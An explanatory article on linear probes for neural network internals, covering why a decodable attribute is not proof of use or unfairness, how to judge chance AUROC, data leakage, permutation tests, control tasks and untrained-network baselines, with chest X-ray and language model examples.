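# Linear probes, encoded attributes and the gap between decodability and use

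## What does a linear probe do, and what does its score show?

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity to predict some attribute of the input. For example, the network might detect disease in chest X-rays, and the probe might predict the patient's race, sex or age, which the network was not designed to report. If the probe predicts the attribute well, the internal activity contains information about it. The score alone doesn't show that the network relies on the attribute or treats some patients unfairly, although readers often draw these conclusions. Much of the research on probes concerns the extra evidence that would support them.

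### Layers, representations and the probe

A neural network turns an input into an output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies them by weights (numbers set during training), adds up the results, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to produce a new list. The list a layer computes for a given input is the input's representation at that layer, also called a hidden state, an activation or an embedding. The last step, the head, turns the final representation into an output, such as a probability of pneumonia.

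To build a probe, a researcher runs a set of inputs through the finished network, records the representation h of each one, and notes its attribute a, say a = 1 for women and a = 0 for men. The network stays frozen, meaning that none of its weights change. The researcher then fits a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a = 1 as

p(a = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v·h + b)))

Here v is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The term v·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products, and b is a constant. The outer function converts the sum v·h + b, which can take any value, into a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. Fitting the probe means choosing v and b so that these probabilities match the known attributes as closely as possible. Geometrically, v is a direction in the space of representations, and the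 probe measures how far each input lies along it. The researcher scores the probe on inputs not used in the fitting, because a classifier with thousands of weights can match even random labels on its training examples.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method in language research, traces it to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word embeddings. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied it to image models. They compared their probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many points at once, and they insisted that the measurement must never influence the model. Their probes predicted the same labels that the model had learned to predict. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured, with almost no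 increases along the way. They also pointed out that a probe doesn't have to predict the same thing as the model. This lets a researcher look for a patient's sex in a model of lung disease.

### Accuracy, AUROC and chance

Suppose a probe for sex gives three women probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 of being women, and gives three men 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With a cut-off at 0.5, it classifies four of the six people correctly, so its accuracy is 67%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher score than a randomly chosen man. The woman scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception pairs 0.4 with 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe with no information about the attribute scores about 0.5.

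The chance level is less obvious for accuracy. If 90 patients in 100 belong to one group, a probe that always names that group is 90% accurate but has learned nothing. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half. This is one reason studies of unevenly sized groups tend to report AUROC. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, a comparison of classifier metrics, found that AUROC changed little as the share of positive cases varied.

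Either number depends on the probe, the model and the data used for each, as Belinkov's formal definition makes clear. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows how much the probe's data can matter, using the example of an auditor who probes a language model for gender. On pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the AUROC is 1.0. On a realistic collection of texts, where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, the same probe on the same model gets 0.70. On a sample of a hundred sentences with sparser cues, it gets 0.55, which is indistinguishable from chance.

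### The probe's weights and the model's weights

The researcher obtains the direction v by fitting a probe after the network has learned its task, and v is not part of the computation that produces the network's output. How a representation affects that output depends on the network's later weights, which may or may not respond to movement along v.

A network with a two-number representation is enough to show the difference. The first number, h1, is the task signal t, which measures how strongly an X-ray suggests pneumonia. The second, h2, is the attribute a, which is 1 for members of some group and 0 for everyone else. The head computes a weighted total and flags the patient if the total exceeds 1. With weights (1, 0) it computes only t, and with weights (1, 0.5) it computes t + 0.5a. The probe uses v = (0, 10) and b = −5.

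| t | a | Probe's p(a = 1) | Head (1, 0) | Head (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.007 | 1.2, flag | 1.2, flag |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.993 | 1.2, flag | 1.7, flag |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.7, no flag | 0.7, no flag |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.7, no flag | 1.2, flag |

The probe is right about every patient, whichever head the network has, because the researcher fits it to h without using the head. Yet the two networks differ on patients with t = 0.7. Changing a from 0 to 1 does not affect the total of head (1, 0), but it raises the total of head (1, 0.5) above the threshold. A model uses an attribute if its output would change if the attribute information in the representation changed and everything else stayed the same. An attribute can be used without changing every decision. At t = 1.2, head (1, 0.5) adds 0.5 for group membership, but the patient would be flagged without it.

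In real networks, the attribute rarely has a coordinate to itself, and several nonlinear layers may separate the probed representation from the output. We can therefore seldom determine whether the network uses the attribute by inspecting the head's weights.

### Four claims that a probe score can seem to support

A probe score above chance on unseen data is evidence that the attribute is decodable. Three further claims need other kinds of evidence: that the model did some computation to extract the attribute, that the model uses it, and that the outcome is unfair to a group. Discussions of probe results tend to conflate all four claims.

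A layer can rearrange or lose information about the input, but it cannot add any. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed out as raw code. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture lets a person recognise the lion quickly. A good probe score might therefore mean that training made the attribute easier to decode, or that it was already easy to decode without training. Even layers with random weights can make an attribute easier to decode. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' error dropped from 8% to 2% across the layers before any training. Belinkov cites several language studies with the same pattern. A claim that a model has learned to extract an attribute thus needs a comparison with an untrained copy of the network or with the raw input.

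According to Belinkov, some early researchers took a good probe score as a sign of how a model achieves its behaviour, and thought linear probes especially likely to reveal the features it uses. Belinkov calls the disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of the method, because the two are trained separately and the probe's score gives no information about the model's original task. Experiments that alter the representation have had mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's representations, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech, and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily reduce performance much.

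Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) provide a cleaner case in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained very small language models on strings of nested brackets, where a model has to close the most recently opened bracket first. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was; on the harder versions of the task, their estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67. Deleting the directions that carried depth did not lower the models' accuracy at all. Blocking the one link that carries information from an opening bracket to its matching closing bracket cut accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one point. Further tests suggested that the decodable directions are not entirely unused, because they play some part in setting up that link. These results come from two-layer models and may not generalize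 well to large ones.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) reports a similar gap for demographic attributes in Mistral-7B, a full-sized open language model. The arrangement of demographic groups inside the model partly mirrors how those groups differ in real opinion surveys. However, replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error.

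Unfairness is even harder to infer from a probe score than use is, because it concerns what happens to people. If pneumonia is more common in the group, t will tend to be higher among its members, and the head with weights (1, 0) will flag more of them without using a. The head with weights (1, 0.5) might be penalising the group, or it might be correcting for X-rays that understate the disease in its members. The probe score is the same in all these cases. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that decodable group membership does not by itself explain unfairness or gaps in performance. A representation may contain only task-relevant features and still reveal the group, because those features are more common in one group than in another.

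Many papers say that a model "encodes" race or sex when their only evidence is a probe score, and this wording makes it easier to mistake decodability for use. Parikh and colleagues keep the word for consistency with the literature, but add in a footnote that it need not mean that the model explicitly represents the attribute or uses it as a shortcut. "Decodable" implies less. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a study of language models' step-by-step reasoning, states that "Decodability is a property of a reader" and treats whether the decoded variable controls behaviour as a separate, causal question.

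Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in their position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". The lowest rung covers associations, the next covers the effects of interventions, and the top covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. Their running example is a language model's refusal to answer harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. To find out whether changing the activations changes the behaviour, the researcher has to intervene on them, for instance by erasing the attribute's direction or steering the model along it.

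Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often papers overstate their results, in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. Roughly half of the claims could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. One recurring pattern was the use of "encodes" based only on a probe. The estimate is uncertain because language models annotated the claims and agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was, and a rerun with the main annotator model lowered the share from 53.5% to 41.9%. The study also measured only how the claims can be read and did not assess whether the underlying findings are right.

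### Why the probe is linear, and what a failure means

Researchers can also use nonlinear probes. A small neural network would often score higher than a linear classifier, and Pimentel and colleagues, whose work Belinkov reviews, argue for the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds. That argument is fair if the goal is to measure total information. For most purposes, though, that is an odd thing to measure, because the raw input always holds at least as much information as any layer.

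A linear probe tests the narrower question of whether the network's next step could easily read the attribute. The head of a typical classifier is linear, and most other layers begin with weighted sums. So if a linear probe can read the attribute, the network could also have read it with a single set of weights, though it may not have done so. Linear probes also have a practical advantage. Alain and Bengio note that fitting one is a convex problem, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. A more powerful probe may compute the attribute itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, warn that a complex probe may show only that the property can be computed from the representation. Hewitt and Liang found that nonlinear probes also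 memorise more readily when tested on control tasks, in which the labels are random. It is less clear why linear readouts work so well in such nonlinear systems. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) calls earlier work on this question largely descriptive and looks for the answer in the networks' architecture.

A drawback of simple probes is that their failures are hard to interpret. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which Nanda and colleagues studied a language model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The information about the board was already in the model when the first probes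 scored poorly.

The likely explanation is that no straight line separates the black stones from the white ones. A stone is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. If ownership is one axis and the player to move is the other, the black cases sit at two opposite corners of a square and the white cases at the other two. Other shapes cause similar problems. Lee and colleagues mention networks that store a word's position in a text as concentric shells, and no flat boundary can separate an inner shell from an outer one.

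Barez and colleagues therefore accept probing as a way to audit a model for sensitive information, but they consider it a misuse to conclude from low accuracy that an attribute is absent. The model may encode the attribute in a form that a linear probe cannot detect, or in a way that doesn't match the researcher's description of it. The probe may also have too few informative examples to find it, as with the auditor's hundred sentences.

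## When is a probe score really above chance, and what does a low score mean?

An AUROC of 0.55 on a hundred sentences, the lowest score in Hai and Li's example of a gender audit, could come from a model whose representations hold no information about gender or from one that separates "he" from "she" perfectly. To tell which, a researcher has to know how high a score luck alone can produce and how low a score a real signal can produce. The wrong measure or a careless data split can hide a real signal or suggest one that isn't there.

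### Groups of unequal size

If 90 of 100 test patients belong to group A and 10 to group B, a probe that always answers "A" is 90% accurate. A probe that correctly places 81 of the A patients and 7 of the B patients has learned something about group membership, yet its accuracy is lower, at 88%.

Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging the share of correct answers in each group. The constant answer gets (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, and the informative probe gets (90% + 70%)/2 = 80%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on language models that grade other models' answers, recommends the measure because it does not depend on how common each group is. However, balanced accuracy still depends on the cut-off. A logistic regression fitted to a 90/10 sample may give almost everyone a probability of belonging to B that is below the 0.5 cut-off. Its balanced accuracy is then close to 50%, even if the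 B patients have the highest probabilities. AUROC would be high in that case because it measures how well the probabilities rank B patients above the others.

*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AUROC overstates the performance of weak classifiers on unbalanced data, as some researchers think. It simulates classifiers of fixed skill on 10,000 cases, with the rarer class making up a half, a tenth or a hundredth of them. The median AUROC was the same in all three settings. Precision, the share of flagged cases that really belong to the rarer class, fell from 0.87 with a tenth to 0.39 with a hundredth at the same point on the curve. Precision matters when the probe is used to pick out individuals, but AUROC is the better measure of whether a representation contains information about an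 attribute.

### Why a perfect fit to the training data means little

Each representation in a large language model may contain 4,096 numbers, which gives a linear probe 4,097 adjustable weights, counting the constant. A result from the 1960s by the information theorist Thomas Cover shows how much freedom this gives. Take N points in d dimensions, in "general position": no three on a line in a plane, no four on a flat surface in ordinary space, and so on. Give each point one of two labels. The number of labellings that a linear probe can separate without error is

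2 · [B(N−1, 0) + B(N−1, 1) + … + B(N−1, d)]

where B(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. In a plane, d = 2. Three points give 2 · (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is every possible labelling. Four points give 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those with matching labels at opposite corners, the same pattern that defeated the first probes for black and white Othello stones.

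Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. For each separable labelling of the old points, if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the labelling becomes two. Otherwise it stays one. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that double equals the number of separable labellings of the old points in one dimension fewer. Starting from a single point and repeating this step gives the formula.

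When N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every non-zero term and equals 2^N, the number of all labellings. A 4,096-dimensional probe can therefore fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples in general position. If the "sex" of each of 3,000 patients is assigned by coin toss, the probe will still reach 100% training accuracy. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, derived a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight, or 8,194 examples for this probe. At that size, it can still separate exactly half of all labellings. By the same formula, the proportion falls sharply from nearly all labellings of 7,500 examples to almost none of 9,000.

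Cover also examined whether such a fit determines how a new point is classified. With 3,000 randomly labelled points in 4,096 dimensions, it does not, because some boundaries that fit the training labels perfectly put the new point in one group and others put it in the other.

Real representations are more constrained than this. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, and that the capacity then depends on the number of dimensions the data span. If 3,000 representations lay exactly in a 500-dimensional subspace, a probe could not fit most random labellings of them. But small deviations from the subspace are enough to restore general position, and overfitting is easy to find in practice. When Hai and Li probed language models on texts that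 mostly lacked demographic cues, the training AUROC stayed near 1 while the held-out AUROC was about 0.7. They also simulated 768-dimensional data for two groups with no true difference between them. A naive estimate from 300 examples placed the groups 3.24 standard deviations apart, while an estimate that compared separate halves of the data gave 0.50.

### Leakage between training and test data

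A held-out score is informative only if the probe could not have learned the held-out labels from closely related training examples. ChestX-ray14, a widely used public collection, contains 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, so splitting the images at random will put many patients in both the training and held-out sets. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to judge whether two of these X-rays show the same person, and it reached an AUROC of 0.994. A patient's recorded race and sex are normally the same in every image, so a probe that picks up individual anatomy can return the label it saw in training without learning anything about race or sex in general.

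*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* shows how much leakage can inflate accuracy. The researchers assigned people random diagnoses and trained image classifiers to predict them from slices of brain scans. Test accuracy was 95% when slices from the same person appeared in both the training and test data, and 50% when each person's slices were kept in only one of the two. The classifiers were full neural networks, but a linear probe trained on their representations would have the same problem.

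In text, training and test examples may share an author's style, a person's name or a sentence template, and this kind of leakage can lower scores as well as raise them. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe for conflicts between a prompt and the facts stored in a language model. Each example with a conflict was paired with a nearly identical one without. A random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. At one layer, accuracy was 24%, far below chance, because the probe tended to give each test example the label of its pair in the training set. Keeping both members of each pair in the same set raised accuracy to 56%.

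The remedy is to split the data by patient, author, name or template, so that everything from one source falls on the same side of the split. How much this matters depends on the data. Hai and Li found that splitting their sentences at random raised AUROC by at most 0.011, because every template appeared with every demographic cue and so did not predict the label. Collected text and hospital records are not guaranteed to be balanced in this way. Studies also report their splits inconsistently. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a systematic review, found that about 31% of the studies it covered represented scans as slices or patches, and that few of those using standard image networks on them reported splitting by person.

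### How high luck can push a score

Even with a clean split, a probe that has learned nothing will rarely score exactly 0.5. If scores are unrelated to group membership, every ordering of the test examples is equally likely, and the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of test examples in the two groups. With 100 people in each, this is √(201/120,000), or about 0.041. An uninformative probe will exceed 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.041 = 0.567 about one time in twenty, so 0.567 is the usual 5% threshold for a one-sided test. If the same 200 people divide into 10 and 190, σ₀ rises to 0.094 and the threshold to 0.65. Unequal groups leave the chance level of AUROC alone but make the score much noisier.

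The formula holds exactly for a finished probe scored once on separate data, with no tied scores. Many studies instead use cross-validation, testing on each part of the data in turn and pooling the results. Hai and Li ran this procedure on pure noise and got a standard deviation 1.17 to 1.31 times the formula's value. When they repeated it with five random splits and treated the results as independent, the false-alarm rate rose from the intended 5% to between 22% and 37%, because all five splits reuse the same sentences. They settled on a standard deviation of 1.4σ₀, which raises the threshold for 100 people per group from 0.567 to 0.594.

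Choosing the best of many layers makes a high score by chance more likely. If a model has 32 layers and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, even when none contains the attribute. With 100 people per group, the best of the 32 AUROCs would average about 0.585. Neighbouring layers have similar representations, so the true inflation is smaller, but few papers calculate it. Scanning layers is still worthwhile. In two of Hai and Li's models, the last layer was never the best, and choosing the best one added between 0.9 and 6 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). Researchers can get this benefit without inflating the score by choosing the layer on one part of the data and reporting its score on another.

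A permutation test handles such complications by measuring luck directly. The researcher shuffles the labels B times, recalculates the score after each shuffle, and computes

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

The simplest permutation test shuffles the test labels and keeps the predictions fixed. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) applies it to a ten-way classifier with 22.6% accuracy on 1,000 test examples. Chance is 10%, and 12.3% would have been enough for significance at the 1% level. None of the 100,000 shuffles reached 22.6%.

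That version accounts for luck in the test set, but not for luck in fitting the probe or choosing among probes. A stricter test repeats the whole procedure on shuffled training labels. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a probing study of language models, refitted the classifier for each of 1,000 shuffles and retuned any tuned settings each time. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) took the highest score across all planned comparisons after each shuffle and compared the real highest score with these. Control tasks also use random labels, but they measure how well a probe can memorise, not how often a given score occurs by chance.

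The shuffling has to follow the structure of the data. In the brain-scan experiment, shuffling the labels of individual slices would give null scores near 50%, so the leaked 95% would look far above chance. Shuffling by person and retraining would give null scores near 95%, because the random diagnoses were in effect one such shuffle. The match between these null scores and the original score would make the leak obvious.

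A p-value doesn't show how strong the signal might be, so it should come with a confidence interval. A common method, the bootstrap, redraws the test patients at random with replacement many times, recalculates the score each time, and keeps the middle 95% of the results. The probe usually isn't refitted, so the interval leaves out the variation that comes from fitting it. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) simulated probes meant to detect whether a model had trained on benchmark questions. With no real signal, a test using this kind of bootstrap gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, against 2% for a permutation test that refitted the probe.

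### When only some texts carry a cue

Every sentence in a matched "he"/"she" pair reveals the attribute, but most ordinary sentences don't. Hai and Li model this with a fraction α of texts that carry a demographic cue. The representations of these texts form two bell-shaped clusters, one for each group, whose centres are s standard deviations apart. The remaining texts form a third cluster midway between them, with labels that are unrelated to their content. The highest AUROC that any probe can then expect is

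α² · Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) · Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The three terms correspond to what can happen when we draw one text from each group. Both carry a cue with probability α², and the probe then ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2). One carries a cue with probability 2α(1 − α), and the ranking is harder because the neutral cluster is only half as far away. Neither does with probability (1 − α)², and the ranking is a coin toss.

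Let α = 0.3 and let s be so large that the probe never misreads a cue. The three terms are then 0.09, 0.42 and 0.245, which sum to 0.755. A probe therefore cannot score above 0.755 on these texts, even if the model represents gender perfectly. Nonlinear probes have the same limit because the neutral texts contain no gender cues.

Hai and Li tested the formula on six open models, from GPT-2 Small to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, for gender, race, religion and age. On matched pairs, all 24 combinations of model and attribute scored 1.000. On sets of 300 sentences with α = 0.3, they scored between 0.67 and 0.73, a little below the ceiling, as expected of probes trained on limited data. The drop from 1.0 to about 0.7 therefore reflects the texts much more than the models. Perfect scores on matched pairs are also useless for ranking models, because any separation s above 4 gives an AUROC over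 0.997, and the estimated values of s ranged from about 8 to 40.

The formula also gives the number of held-out texts an audit needs. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real signal, the minimum is about 2.06 / (AUROC − 0.5)², where AUROC is the expected score.

| Share of texts with a cue | Best AUROC, very large s | Texts needed | Best AUROC, s = 2 | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
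| 30% | 0.755 | 32 | 0.647 | 95 |
| 10% | 0.595 | 230 | 0.551 | 790 |
| 5% | 0.549 | 870 | 0.526 | 3,100 |
| 1% | 0.510 | 20,800 | 0.505 | 76,000 |

The same calculation can be reversed to give a detection threshold, the smallest share of marked texts that an audit of n texts can detect. When s is small, the threshold is about 2.05(z₁ + z₂)/(s√n), where z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection, or 0 for a 50% chance. When s is above about 6, as in every model Hai and Li measured, greater separation hardly lowers the threshold, which is 1.645/√(3n) for a 50% chance of detection. For 300 texts that is 5.5%, or about 17 texts. The small-s formula with s = 10 would give 2%, which is far too low. Both formulas assume the best possible probe. In simulations, probes that had to learn from data needed a share of marked texts 2 to 2.5 times as large.

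The model's least realistic assumption is that texts without an explicit cue contain no information about the attribute. Hai and Li enforced this by giving their neutral sentences random labels, so their mixed texts are artificial. They then tested the assumption on neutral sentences about professions. A gender probe trained only on explicit cues separated male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. When they made the neutral labels follow the occupational stereotype 75% of the time, the AUROC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 as explicit cues became rare, instead of falling to 0.5. Counting pronouns and group names may therefore understate the signal available in natural text. The formula also assumes that the clusters are normally distributed with the same spread, and that neutral texts lie near their midpoint. The last condition clearly failed in two of the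 24 combinations, although the predictions there were no worse than elsewhere.

### Mistaking a weak audit for a clean model

Suppose a model separates every explicit gender cue perfectly, and an auditor tests it on 100 texts, of which five contain a cue. The best expected AUROC is 0.549. With 50 texts per group, σ₀ is 0.058 and the 5% threshold is 0.595, so even the best probe would pass only about 20% of the time. Otherwise, the auditor would find no significant evidence that gender is decodable and might report that the model does not encode gender. With 2,000 texts of the same kind, the threshold falls to 0.521 and the same probe would pass about 98% of the time.

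Hai and Li advise reporting the smaller audit as "underpowered", not "unbiased". For an AUROC of 0.55 on 50 texts per group, the confidence interval runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.66, which includes both chance and the 0.549 ceiling of a model that represents gender perfectly. To argue that an attribute is not linearly decodable, a researcher would need to state the smallest signal that matters and show that the interval lies below it. A more flexible probe is unlikely to help with a small audit. In Hai and Li's tests on 300 texts, two kinds of nonlinear probe scored a median of 0.068 and 0.015 lower than the linear probe.

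A low score can come from a software error, which more data will not fix. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports a probe of Mistral-7B with an AUROC of 0.534 and an interval from 0.48 to 0.59, which looks like an ordinary null result. The cause was a duplicated marker at the start of each input, inserted by two successive steps of the program. Removing the duplicate changed both the score and the choice of layer. A routine check is to run the same code on an attribute that is certainly decodable, such as the presence of a particular word, and see whether the probe detects it.

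## What else could explain a high score?

Suppose a probe predicts gender with an AUROC of 0.9 on texts by people who do not appear in its training data, the sample is large, and a permutation test rules out luck. The score could still be weaker evidence about the model than it seems, for any of three reasons, each of which needs its own control. The probe itself may have learned the task from its labelled examples. The texts may contain such obvious cues to gender that a classifier that only counts words would do as well. Or the probe may be detecting something correlated with gender, such as the topic of the text.

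### Did the probe learn the task itself?

Probes are trained on labels, so part of their accuracy may come from the labels rather than from anything the model has computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe receives the representation of one word in a sentence and chooses among 45 tags, such as "adjective" or "plural noun".

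To build the control task, they assign a random tag to each distinct word in the vocabulary and use it for every occurrence of that word. If "dog" is assigned "preposition", it has that tag in every sentence. They train the same kind of probe on the same representations with these made-up tags and test it on new sentences. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, the probe can only succeed by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

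These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by a tenth of a point, but it can also learn a nearly arbitrary assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. It often mistook "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for a plural name, and Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe itself was combining signs of plurality with signs of a proper name. Shrinking the probe raised selectivity a lot, but dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe by switching off random units during training, lowered it from 4.5 to 4.1. Even the linear probe memorised enough to get 71% of the random tags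 right, so using a linear probe doesn't rule out memorisation.

The same method works for a personal attribute. To check a gender probe on job applications, a researcher tosses a coin once for each applicant name and labels every application with that name with the result. For X-rays, the researcher tosses a coin once for each patient and gives all of that patient's images the same label. If the real groups differ in size, the random labels should be split in the same proportion.

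The control task is informative only when the same names or patients occur in both the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang note that no probe can do better on a control task than the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance on the rest. If the researcher splits the data by name or by patient, no test name or patient occurs in training, and any probe will get about 50% on the coin tosses. Memorising names cannot help with the real attribute either, so the control task is not needed to rule out memorisation. Suppose instead that names do recur, and a probe gets 95% on real gender and 85% on coin tosses. Memorisation could account for much of the 95%. If the probe still gets 93% on names it has never seen, it evidently did not need to memorise names.

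Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call the choice between "the representation encodes the structure" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy. They argue that a probe that predicts tags from representations has learned the task, and that it could do so only because the representations contained the information.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, raise a more practical problem. If random labels isolate what the probe can learn by itself, accuracy on them should not depend on which representation the probe is given. They ran the part-of-speech control on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset weights. Control accuracy was lower on the reset copy, falling from 49% to 36% for logistic regression and from 70% to 46% for a nonlinear probe. For a third method, which trains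 a prefix that gets GPT-2 itself to output the tag, it fell from 74% to 8%. This third method seems to learn very little by itself, since on the real task with the reset copy it barely beat always answering with the most common tag. But it had the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model, so by that measure it would be the least trustworthy.

Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily the probe can tell one word from another. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, ELMo's second layer had slightly lower tagging accuracy (96.6%) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4), which they attribute to word identity being harder to read from the second layer. Selectivity is most useful for choosing among ordinary probes on one representation, and is less reliable for ranking representations or models.

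Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the representations, though only the sender has the labels. Both train a probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next batch, and repeat. Sending a label to which the current probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits at p = 0.9. If the attribute follows a simple pattern in the representations, the probe can learn it from a few examples and the remaining labels take few bits, whereas arbitrary labels keep taking many bits for much longer.

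Description lengths can differ greatly even when accuracies are close. On ELMo's first layer, a nonlinear probe predicted 97.5% of real tags and 91.9% of random ones correctly, but the real tags took 96,000 bits and the random ones 515,000. At the input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but they still took 302,000 bits, against 173,000 for the real ones. With this method, researchers also don't have to search for a suitably weak probe. In Voita and Titov's tests, description lengths were stable across ten probe settings, while accuracies were not.

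### Does the input give the attribute away?

A selective probe may still be telling us only about the input. Pimentel and colleagues put this in terms of mutual information. If T is the attribute and R the representation, then

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the attribute, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation. Since a layer cannot add information about the input, I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S), where S is the sentence. This is the data-processing inequality. For a language model such as BERT, they argue that the two amounts are equal. Two different sentences will practically never produce exactly the same representations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them.

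Because the total amount of information then depends on the text rather than the model, Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need a proper definition of how easy the information is to extract. Until they have one, Pimentel and colleagues suggest measuring how much more information a representation provides than a version of the input with some information deliberately removed. For parts of speech, they compared BERT's representation of a word in context with the word alone. BERT's representation provided more information in only five of eleven languages, because most words have the same part of speech in nearly every context. For grammatical relations between words, it provided more in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

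The most common baseline of this kind is an untrained network. The researcher copies the model's architecture, gives it random weights, feeds it the same inputs and trains the same probe on the result. If the probe scores higher on the real model, the difference must come from training. With logistic regression, Li and colleagues identified the type of a named entity (such as a person, date or organisation) 88% of the time from GPT-2 and 30% of the time from its random copy. When the task was to tell whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the probe scored 81% on GPT-2, only three points higher than on the random copy. Always giving the most common answer would also have scored 78%.

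Probes can also do surprisingly well on networks with random weights, as in Alain and Bengio's network for handwritten digits. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained contextual layer on top of ELMo's word embeddings, and their probe got 96.3% on part-of-speech tagging, within a point of both trained layers. In chest X-rays, probes can predict race even from untrained networks and from networks trained only on everyday photographs. This undermines the claim that a model learned about race in order to detect disease. It is less decisive when a probe scores higher on the trained network than on an untrained one, because the untrained network may scramble its input so badly that it is easy to beat. A simple classifier working directly on the text might beat it too.

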